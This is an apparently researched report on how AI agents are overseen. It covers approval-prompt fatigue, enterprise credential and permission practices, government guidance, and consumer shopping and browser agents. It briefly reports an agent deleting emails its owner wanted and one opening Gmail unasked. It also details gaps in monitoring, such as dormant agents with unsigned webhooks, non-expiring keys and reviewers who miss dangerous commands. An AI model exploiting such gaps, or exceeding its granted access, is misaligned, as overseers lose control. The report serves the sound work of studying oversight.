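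Until recently, researchers assumed that people reviewing agents' actions become fatigued, but did not measure it. In June 2026, Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* noted that a study of real reviewers would apparently produce the first fatigue curve for agents' actions. The paper used simulated reviewers instead. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Under these assumptions, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent all 125 actions to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

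Anthropic's figures, published two months later, give two rough catch rates for real testers, both lower than any in Turan's model. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and 5% later on. The drop supports the idea that extra prompts wear down attention. But the figures also suggest that cutting the number of prompts wouldn't fix manual approval on its own, since testers who had seen only a few still missed most of the dangerous commands.

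The best evidence on how approval changes over months comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When they pooled all the reviews and sorted them by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and written comments per review fell by 22%. This larger rise in approvals is harder to interpret because people who did many reviews may make up more of the last tenth.

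These reviewers were working on real projects, which is the main thing the laboratory studies lack. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments.

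*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 36 programmers, examined what restores attention. An agent wrote code that was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes passed the checks despite a hidden defect. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

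Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These small samples suggest that a failure makes people more careful only briefly. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Permission prompts seldom provide such feedback, so someone who approves a command that copies a password to a stranger's server may never learn of the mistake.

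## What companies let their agents do

The people in the experiments judged one action at a time. A company makes a larger decision before the agent acts, when someone gives it an account and chooses what that account can do. The employee who later answers a permission prompt may not know how much the agent can access, and some agents run on a schedule with nobody there to answer prompts.

Most of the evidence on what companies let their agents do comes from surveys that security vendors commissioned. A smaller amount comes from companies' own systems and from the engineers who build agents, and some of it conflicts with the surveys.

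### How a company's agent gets its access

An agent that checks a company's supplier invoices and prepares payments needs to read a mailbox, look up contracts and enter payments in the accounting system. It needs a credential for each of these systems and can do whatever the account behind that credential can do, so its access depends on whose account it uses.

Giving the agent its own account is usually the safest choice. An administrator can let that account prepare payments but not send them, check its logs to see what the agent did, and close it without affecting anyone else.

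An employee can avoid the work of setting up a separate account for an agent by letting it use theirs. The agent can then open everything the employee can, and the logs record its actions as the employee's. If colleagues also use the agent, they may gain the same access. For example, a clerk could ask an agent running under the finance director's account for a file that only the director is allowed to open. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

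Developers can also give the agent an API key (a password for software) that other programs already use. Nobody can then tell from the logs which program acted. Replacing the key means updating every program that uses it, so people tend to put it off.

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 54.5% said their organisations require a separate identity for every agent and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% require one but enforce it inconsistently. Only 3%, about six organisations, said agents share or inherit credentials. The practice is probably more common, because some agents presumably use an employee's account or a shared key where companies don't enforce separate identities.

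Other surveys have similar findings. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. The finding in its title would be expected if many agents work under employees' accounts. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, describes companies relying on shared credentials with broad permissions. Okta sells software for managing logins, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

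### Why access outlasts the task

Nobody has a reason to look for permissions an agent doesn't need, because they don't cause the kind of failure that leads someone to fix a missing one. In Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely get to that point.

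Amazon Web Services interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, and Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. A security team can't remove an agent's access if it never learns that the agent exists.

Agents can also keep their access after a project ends. EMA's respondents reported that about 30% of their agent pilots had stopped indefinitely. Many of those agents had credentials and access to live systems that nobody removed, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, though the company doesn't say how many.

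Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days. An agent that prepares a quarterly report could go 60 days without running, but not 180, so 44% is the better estimate of the share of agents that had been abandoned. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes anything because "in most companies nobody owns it".

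Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their configurations. It reported that 70% of agents had a sensitive connection, but this figure is less informative because Arrakis counted marketing platforms and AI services as sensitive along with cloud storage. All these percentages are shares of agents, so one customer with a thousand forgotten experiments would affect them far more than a customer with ten agents in daily use. The customers had also chosen to buy a product for finding such problems.

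A dormant agent doesn't attempt anything, so its access mostly matters if someone else uses it. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all enabled agents, had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when a message arrives, without checking who sent the message. An outsider who found the address could start the agent with all its old access. The access of agents in regular use matters more for harm that begins with the AI system's own mistakes or goals, but Arrakis's figures on keys and connections don't separate active agents from dormant ones.

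Employees' access rights also accumulate, and an agent that works under an employee's account gets all of them. Syskit, which sells software for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for that system at US and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 41% had shared-document sites in SharePoint that were open to all staff without restriction. A third had files shared with "Everyone". An assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot makes a forgotten salary spreadsheet much easier to find, though it doesn't change who may open it.

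About three quarters of these organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, and 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand. It isn't clear whether the 43% is a share of all the organisations or only of those that had deployed or piloted a tool. If it is a share of all of them, as many as 57% of those that used a tool may have done a thorough review, and Poireault's headline would be wrong. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it, the arrangement most likely to produce a confused deputy.

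### What the security surveys found

Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz reports that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and that about three in ten would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

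The 70% figure measures change, and even a small change counts. A company that now lets an agent close duplicate support tickets without asking could truthfully give the same answer as one that lets an agent reconfigure its network. The three-in-ten figure comes closer to measuring access that could do serious damage, but "would let" includes companies that haven't granted that access.

Illumio's respondents were also more confident when answering a general question than a specific one. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Software practitioners showed a similar pattern in their answers about permission requests.

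Only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which Zorz calls odd. Respondents could name only two, so the rest may also define permissions but rely more on other controls. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits if companies conclude that they neglect this kind of limit.

In EMA's survey of 202 respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they provision agents with least privilege. At least 61% therefore had that confidence but didn't say they used least privilege, the method designed to limit agents to the access they need.

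Cequence Security announced this as 94% of enterprises trusting their agents and only 33% enforcing it, which drops the word "somewhat". It also groups together the other two thirds, whose broad permissions may be reviewed periodically, rarely or never. The survey included organisations that were only evaluating agents. With 202 respondents, the margin of error on the 32.7% is about six or seven percentage points either way, even if the sample was random.

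Still, most companies seem to set an agent's permissions in advance and not check them again when the agent acts. Only 34.2% of EMA's respondents said they evaluate whether an agent is authorised at that moment. 14% set no restrictions on connections through MCP. Most of the others keep a list of approved connections, but just under half of the companies with a list have a dedicated team to maintain and audit it.

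Unlike the figures above, Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security professionals published with the security vendor Netskope, shows which systems agents can change. It reports that agents have write access to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations, email at 40%, code repositories at 25% and identity providers at 8%. An identity provider manages a company's logins, so an agent that can change it may be able to create accounts or give itself more rights. These percentages appear to count an organisation if even one of its agents has such access, and they don't separate agents that can act freely from those that need approval.

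The same report found that 31% of organisations rely mainly on written policies and employees' compliance to enforce their AI security rules, and another 11% have nothing. Rules about what agents should access may be sensible, but they don't stop an agent that already has the credentials.

### Limits on agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), a survey of people who build agents, is the best evidence that companies limit how long agents work before a person intervenes. The survey received 306 responses, but only 86 described agents in production or pilot use, and the builders of only 60 of those agents answered the question about how long the agent works before a person has to intervene. Of those 60 agents, 68% worked for at most ten steps, and 47% for fewer than five.

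The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had built agents that follow a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It does each task on its own but can't choose to do a different one. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with automated checks on its output.

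Some teams limited access as well as autonomy. An agent that investigated faults in live systems could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the systems. Another agent had only the permissions of the person using it. Teams whose agents could change things ran automatic checks in a sandbox before any change reached a live system.

These teams mostly wanted reliability. They limited the number of steps because long tasks were complex, slow and unpredictable. The interviewees put the quality of results ahead of security. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and models have become much more reliable since then, so companies may have relaxed the limits they set for reliability. They would have less reason to change limits that protect data.

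A ten-step limit is also less restrictive than it sounds. In Anthropic's records, one prompt to Claude Code leads to about ten actions on average. An agent needs only two actions to read a customer database and send the contents elsewhere, and Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. A step limit gives people regular chances to notice a problem, but it doesn't restrict what an agent can do between those checks.

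The sample also leans towards teams in the researchers' professional networks and people who attended events and courses connected with the University of California, Berkeley. A random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68% figure. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tighter technical limits on the company's own coding agents. Codex must run in a sandbox that either limits it to reading files or also lets it write to approved folders. It can reach expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and the company blocks some outright, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Administrators set these requirements centrally and employees can't override them. The security team also gets logs of prompts, approvals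 and tool calls, which help it work out why an agent did something suspicious.

OpenAI's command rules let Codex run some common, harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as listing proposed code changes on GitHub or viewing the logs of a running service. The published examples are narrow and read-only, but the blanket Python rules that Trębacz and colleagues found among OpenAI's internal users may also apply outside the sandbox. OpenAI's account is good evidence of what a careful company requires, but employees' own settings can undo some of those requirements.

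For *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use Claude Code's automated review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and the engineer who ran the overnight agent personally checks the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code. At the software company Gusto, an engineer working on production infrastructure turns automated review off and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the automated reviewer approve messages to other people.

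These accounts come from satisfied customers in a vendor's marketing article, so they can't establish what is typical, but they show how a company can combine long unattended runs with strict limits. Gusto also reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that automated review blocked. It's hard to say whether these blocks were useful protection or needless interruptions without knowing how many of the actions were harmful.

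### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Surveys on autonomy asked about quite different things:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | AI takes decisions and actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents act alone on low-risk tasks, and people review riskier actions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | People stay involved in most tasks | 24% |
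| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents are fully autonomous | 13% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently in security operations, including some fixes | 14% |
| Darktrace | AI can act in security operations with human approval | 70% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's results are compatible with Illumio's. The Alliance found that 53% of companies let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and another 13% let them act alone on all tasks. Together, that means 66% let agents act without approval on at least some tasks, which is close to Illumio's 70%. The two may be describing similar companies, but Illumio presents its figure as a sign that agents' authority is growing faster than companies' control over them, while the Alliance presents its own as a sign that autonomy "isn't absolute".

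Counting plans alongside current practice can also inflate a figure. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat. In it, 56% of organisations with autonomous agents either let them make certain production changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. The published figure doesn't separate the two groups. It was 75% a month earlier, and since companies rarely reverse such policies that quickly, much of the fall may come from different people answering.

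Two articles, apparently about the same survey, describe one of its results differently. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), an announcement carried by The Agile Brand Guide, reports that 77% of companies "require" human approval in IT operations. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% "hesitate" to let AI act without such approval, which could include companies that allow this anyway. The wording is also ambiguous in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. This might describe what the software is able to do or what the company permits.

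Vendors' interests affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline. But Darktrace and Riverbed sell to the same kind of customer and published figures that show restraint, so commercial interest doesn't make every result alarming. Commercial interest is a better reason to distrust an announcement's framing than to reject its numbers.

The results also depend on who was asked. Illumio and EMA questioned decision-makers, who may never have configured an agent, while Pan and colleagues questioned engineers who had built agents. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. Darktrace suggests that executives may overestimate what their organisations have deployed. But the difference is only four percentage points, so seniority alone can't explain much of the gap between the two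 bodies of evidence.

Decision-makers may also not know about every agent. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to see their agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown one in the past year. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company, reports that 80% of leaders claim complete or strong oversight of agents, and calls its own figures "undoubtedly high". Managers can't report agents that employees connect to work accounts without telling anyone, so surveys of managers could understate access even when a vendor would like to exaggerate it.

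The studies also cover different kinds of agents. Pan and colleagues mostly studied agents that a team had built for one job and tested before release. Arrakis counted every enabled agent it found, including forgotten ones, and Syskit asked about assistants that search whatever an employee can open. A bank could run a carefully limited agent for customer questions while its staff create dozens of others that nobody reviews. That bank would look much more cautious in a study of its official projects than in a scan of its accounts.

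Separating access from autonomy resolves much of the remaining disagreement. The best evidence of restraint concerns autonomy, such as how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, while the more worrying findings mostly concern access, such as broad permissions, missing reviews and keys that never expire. The same agent can have limited autonomy and broad access. The invoice agent, for example, might stop for approval after every fifth step but have a key to the whole accounting system. The company then depends on a person noticing a wrong payment, and people in the experiments often approved things they should have refused.

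At least 27% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents showed no sign of human involvement, which suggests that a person isn't always watching. A few busy agents that run unattended could account for most of those calls, so the figure is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that most deployed agents stop within ten steps.

### What government agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The advice isn't binding. The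 agencies have no product to sell, but they also lose nothing when a company works more slowly.

The guidance includes an invented example that resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the activity looks like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

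To prevent this, the agencies recommend least privilege and a separate identity for each agent, with its own cryptographic keys. They want organisations to check an agent's authorisation at every request, because a permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong an hour later. If a task briefly needs more access, the organisation should grant it for that task and withdraw it immediately afterwards. The agencies also say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

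No survey has measured compliance with the guidance, but several findings come close to individual recommendations:

| Recommendation | Nearest evidence on practice |
|---|---|
| Give an agent only the privileges its task needs | 32.7% of organisations provision agents this way, according to EMA |
| Give each agent its own identity | 54.5% require this and enforce it, according to EMA |
| Check authorisation at every request | 34.2% check when the agent acts, according to EMA |
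| Use credentials that expire when the job is complete | 19% of agents had keys or tokens that never expire, according to Arrakis |
| Keep a register of agents and deny access to any that aren't on it | 53% have an automated central inventory, according to EMA |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | About three in ten would let an agent change production unchecked, according to Illumio |
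| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, according to Pan and colleagues |

Some rows make companies' practices look better than they are, and others make them look worse. An inventory meets only half of the recommendation on registers, since a company can list its agents and still let unlisted ones log in. The 19% counts only credentials that never expire, and many of the others could remain valid for months after their task ends. EMA says 47% of organisations can't reliably list their agents, but SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that this figure includes 18% that keep an inventory by hand. That may be adequate for a company with five agents. Pan and colleagues also collected their data before the guidance came out.

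OpenAI follows much of this advice. It confines its coding agents, restricts their network access, stores their login credentials securely and keeps detailed logs. It departs from the advice on approval by letting an automated reviewer allow even a high-risk action if the reviewer rates the user's authorisation as sufficient. The agencies do suggest having a second agent check tasks against policy, but they also want a person to approve high-impact actions.

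Companies depart furthest from the advice to keep agents away from sensitive work. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to its core systems, including those for customer records, support requests and company data. An agent without access to such systems is safer, but it can't do much of the work companies want agents for. Least privilege is less demanding, because it still lets the agent do sensitive work, but by EMA's figures about two thirds of organisations don't apply it.

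## Consumers' money, email and browsers

Someone who uses an agent at home has no administrator to give it a separate account or limit what it can do. An agent asked to book a weekend away might search the user's email for the dates, compare hotels and pay with a saved card. It can reach these accounts through connectors or a web browser. A connector, which the user usually sets up through an OAuth login, covers one service and may limit the agent to certain actions, such as reading email but not sending it. An agent built into a browser needs no such setup, because it can use any site where the user is already logged in. Like command-line access, this makes it hard for the user to predict everything the agent could do.

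### What people say they would let an agent buy

Pollsters have asked consumers about this many times, with very different results. Gartner (2026) and YouGov published their own polls. Chain Store Age reports one by the consulting firm Accenture, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports one by the marketing agency Croud. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports one that Morning Consult ran for Visa.

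| Poll | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Croud, August 2026 | AI buying something for them without their approving that transaction | 69% |
| YouGov | Being at least somewhat likely to let AI make purchases | 42% |
| Morning Consult for Visa, October 2026 | Trusting AI to handle transactions | 23% |
| YouGov, 2025 | Trusting AI to place orders | 14% |
| Gartner, January 2026 | AI making purchase decisions | 11% at most, depending on the product |
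| Accenture | An agent shopping autonomously and even completing purchases | 9% |

Much of the difference between the survey results comes from how the questions were worded. The 42% is three times the result of YouGov's 2025 poll, but someone can expect to use a shopping agent one day without trusting the current ones. Croud's 69% seems to include anyone who would let AI make at least one purchase, however small, while Accenture asked about an agent that does all the shopping on its own.

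Many people who are willing to use a shopping agent still want to approve its purchases. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports that 53% of the likely users in a YouGov survey would want to approve even purchases under $100. Chain Store Age reports that in surveys by Radial, a logistics company, also 53% wanted to approve any purchase before it went through. Among 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, Visa (2026) found that 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than 40% would let one access their payment credentials.

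Most of these polls come from companies that sell payment, marketing or delivery services. The most recent one with no such sponsor named is an Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults from February 2026. In it, 27% of Generation Z respondents, born between 1997 and 2012, would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, according to Practical Ecommerce. The share among all adults was presumably lower, since older people were less willing in YouGov's survey. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an academic poll in which fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make unsupervised decisions on matters such as hiring and loans. Those are decisions about people, and someone who would not let AI make them could still let an agent reorder household supplies.

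### The approval step in shopping agents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay on websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

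Wahba describes the wallet as letting agents pay within limits the customer sets, but OpenAI presents that as a later step. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company expects users to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. So for now, an agent using the wallet has access to money but very little autonomy in spending it.

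A fingerprint confirms who approved a purchase but doesn't show that they read the details. Still, a price and a list of items are much easier to judge than a shell command, and about two thirds of the non-programmers who approved actions one by one in Yan's experiment refused a $25 lounge pass they hadn't asked for. Approval works less well when the mistake isn't visible on the payment screen. Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents never asked whether the television had to work with games, and a buyer who saw its name and price might not notice that it was unsuitable.

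Other agents have had weaker controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents' safety features, reports that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, continues on its own once the user has started it. OpenAI decides which of ChatGPT Agent's operations count as sensitive. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, it opened Gmail without asking.

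A shop can also refuse an agent that its customer has authorised. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). This protects some customers from their agents' mistakes, although Amazon may have other reasons for it. Amazon can only block agents it recognises, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records that it threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

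### Purchases that agents have completed

Good counts of completed purchases are hard to find. During the 2025 holiday season, Visa said its trials had produced hundreds of AI-driven transactions, according to PaymentsJournal. That figure counts actual payments, but only in trials, and it is a year old. In autumn 2026 the heads of Target and Kohl's described sales through agents as small, but neither gave a number in the remarks Wahba quotes. A November analysis by the consulting firm Bain found that AI assistants brought in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

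Larger numbers often measure AI's influence on shopping. For example, Wahba cites an estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in a year. An assistant can support a sale by answering a question about a product, which the customer then buys in the usual way.

Surveys of past purchases conflict even more than those on willingness. Only 6% of Radial's respondents said they had placed an order through an AI assistant. But HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 38% of people surveyed by the marketing company Omnisend said they had completed a purchase inside ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about half of US adults use chatbots, so if Omnisend's respondents resembled US adults, about three quarters of chatbot users would have bought something inside ChatGPT, which is hard to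 believe. OpenAI also moved away from its Instant Checkout feature soon after launching it in autumn 2025, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Some of Omnisend's respondents probably counted purchases they made on a shop's website after following a link from ChatGPT. Radial's 6% is more plausible, but even that may include orders in which a person did most of the work.

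Retailers can't easily answer the question from their own records. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds an unfamiliar retailer but who then buys elsewhere. More than half of the people who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still complete the purchase there. A retailer that sees an agent visit and no sale can't tell whether the agent failed or the customer bought the product without using the agent.

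The evidence therefore isn't enough to estimate how much money agents spend for consumers. It suggests the amount is small compared with ordinary online shopping, even though the number of payment tools Stein counted grew 34-fold in just over a year.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the best large study of a consumer agent, Perplexity's Comet. It covers desktop use between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent and used a model to classify all their agentic requests, meaning those in which the agent took control of the browser or acted through a connected application. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity.

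Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media and entertainment for 16%, and shopping for 10%. Google's document tools were the most common site, with 12.0% of requests, followed by email services (11.2%), LinkedIn (9.4%), YouTube (7.0%) and Amazon (3.5%). The first three made up about a third of requests, and people normally log in to use them, so using the agent routinely involved access to personal accounts.

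Most requests asked the agent to find, summarise or edit something. A minority involved actions that affect other people, accounts or money:

| Request | Share of all agentic requests |
|---|---|
| Manage settings or profiles | 4.33% |
| Register for or log in to accounts | 2.32% |
| Complete job applications | 2.31% |
| Create social media posts or messages | 2.28% |
| Delete emails or unsubscribe from them | 1.75% |
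| Send social media or text messages | 1.39% |
| Send professional connection requests or messages | 1.12% |
| Send emails | 0.55% |
| Book flights or other transport | 0.26% |
| Buy services | 0.21% |
| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18% |
| Book lodging | 0.10% |

Some labels sound more serious than the requests they cover. For example, Yang and colleagues count a request to group browser tabs by topic as managing settings.

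The table omits purchases of goods because they made up less than 5% of requests about shopping for goods, the cut-off for publishing a task's share, and so less than 0.45% of all requests. Requests to buy or book goods, services, transport or lodging made up between about 0.6% and 1.0% of all requests, while about 3% asked the agent to send some kind of message. People asked the agent to put goods in a shopping cart at least four times as often as they asked it to buy them. Many may have wanted to check the cart and place the order themselves, which would fit what people say in polls.

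These are shares of requests, so the proportion of people who ever asked the agent to buy something could be much higher. Yang and colleagues also counted what people asked the agent to do, not what it managed to do. Labelling errors can especially distort rare categories. In a check against 1,000 requests that people had labelled, even when the model had the broader category right, it got the task right 81% of the time. If it mislabelled one product search in 50 as a purchase, that would add more than 0.1 percentage points to a category that makes up less than 0.45% of requests.

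The users weren't typical consumers either. People who got access on the first day were 4.3% of Comet's users but made 18.9% of its agentic requests. Digital technology workers were 28% of the people who used the agent, and about half of them were software developers. Perplexity began replacing this version of the agent the day after the study period ended, and users may make bolder requests of a newer one. The records also show only the sites the agent used, not others it may have been able to access, such as a bank the user was logged in to while asking it to summarise a document.

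### Inboxes and personal agents

Email management made up 5.7% of the Comet requests, but 11.2% took place on email services, so about half of the requests on email sites had another main purpose, such as research or a job application. An inbox is useful to an agent for many tasks because it contains travel bookings, receipts and other personal details. It also receives password-reset links, so an agent that can read it may be able to get into other accounts.

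Within email management, 49% of requests involved searching or filtering messages, 33% writing or editing them, 31% deleting or unsubscribing, and 10% sending. A personal agent has deleted emails that its owner wanted to keep, though many people may see clearing out mail as low-risk. Most email services keep deleted messages for a while before removing them permanently, but a sent message usually can't be recalled after a few seconds.

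Some personal agents work across several accounts at once. OpenClaw, an open-source example, runs on a computer its user controls and takes instructions through messaging apps. Users choose which model it runs on and which accounts it can reach, so no single company has a record of its use like Perplexity's. Download counts don't show which accounts people connected. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, who might one day use its dots, but that figure doesn't show how many people have connected one to their accounts.

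### What data people would let an agent share

Booking a hotel or paying a bill also means passing personal data to other companies. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 US adults to imagine that they were training a personal assistant of the future. The researchers discarded two people's answers as invalid. In 20 scenarios, the assistant asked to share specific data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. In five of them, it also asked for data it didn't need. Participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

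The answers varied a good deal by tool. For data that the task did need, they included:

| Tool | Always share | Share this time | Refuse this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | 32.2% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Email, for work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Cloud storage, for travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |

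Cloud storage came last because the travel scenarios used it for documents such as passport scans. The kind of data mattered as much as the kind of task. Participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time but almost always shared meeting details. Older people chose "always share" less often, and people who knew AI well or used it often were more willing to share. Those who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always share" for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% for all participants. Naming finance as a concern made no difference, perhaps because people were already more careful with money.

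Participants also shared a lot of data that the task didn't require. They shared it about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They had been asked about privacy at the start and saw a warning on every question, so they may have been more careful than usual. But they may also have been less careful because they weren't risking their real passports.

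Because people can't answer a prompt for every piece of data, Wu and colleagues tested whether software could answer for them. Their system gave a language model a person's earlier decisions and background, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of the quarter it was most confident about. Accuracy was 66.9% when the system had none of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four scenarios.

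These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers, and 69% of those were "always". A program that shared everything would have scored 69%, slightly better than the system without any history. The full system also chose to share in about 15% of the cases where the person had answered "never", which is the more harmful kind of mistake. More than half of the survey answers were to share or refuse only this time, and the test left these out. The system can learn people's firm preferences, but the study doesn't show that it can handle the cases where they wanted to decide for themselves.

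### Whether findings about programmers apply

The figures on allow rules and bypass mode don't apply to most consumer products, including ChatGPT's agent mode, because these have no equivalent settings. How much autonomy a consumer's agent has depends mainly on the company's defaults. If OpenAI replaced the security check on each purchase with a monthly spending limit, many customers' agents would gain autonomy at once, and some customers might not notice.

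Consumers probably also approve prompts without reading them, though not to the same degree as programmers. A programmer may see dozens of technical prompts in a day, while someone using ChatGPT Wallet sees one when they expect to pay. That person is more likely to read it than Anthropic's testers were to read the command in the middle of their coding work. But this applies only to actions that trigger a prompt, and Comet's users could have the agent send messages or delete email without approving each step.

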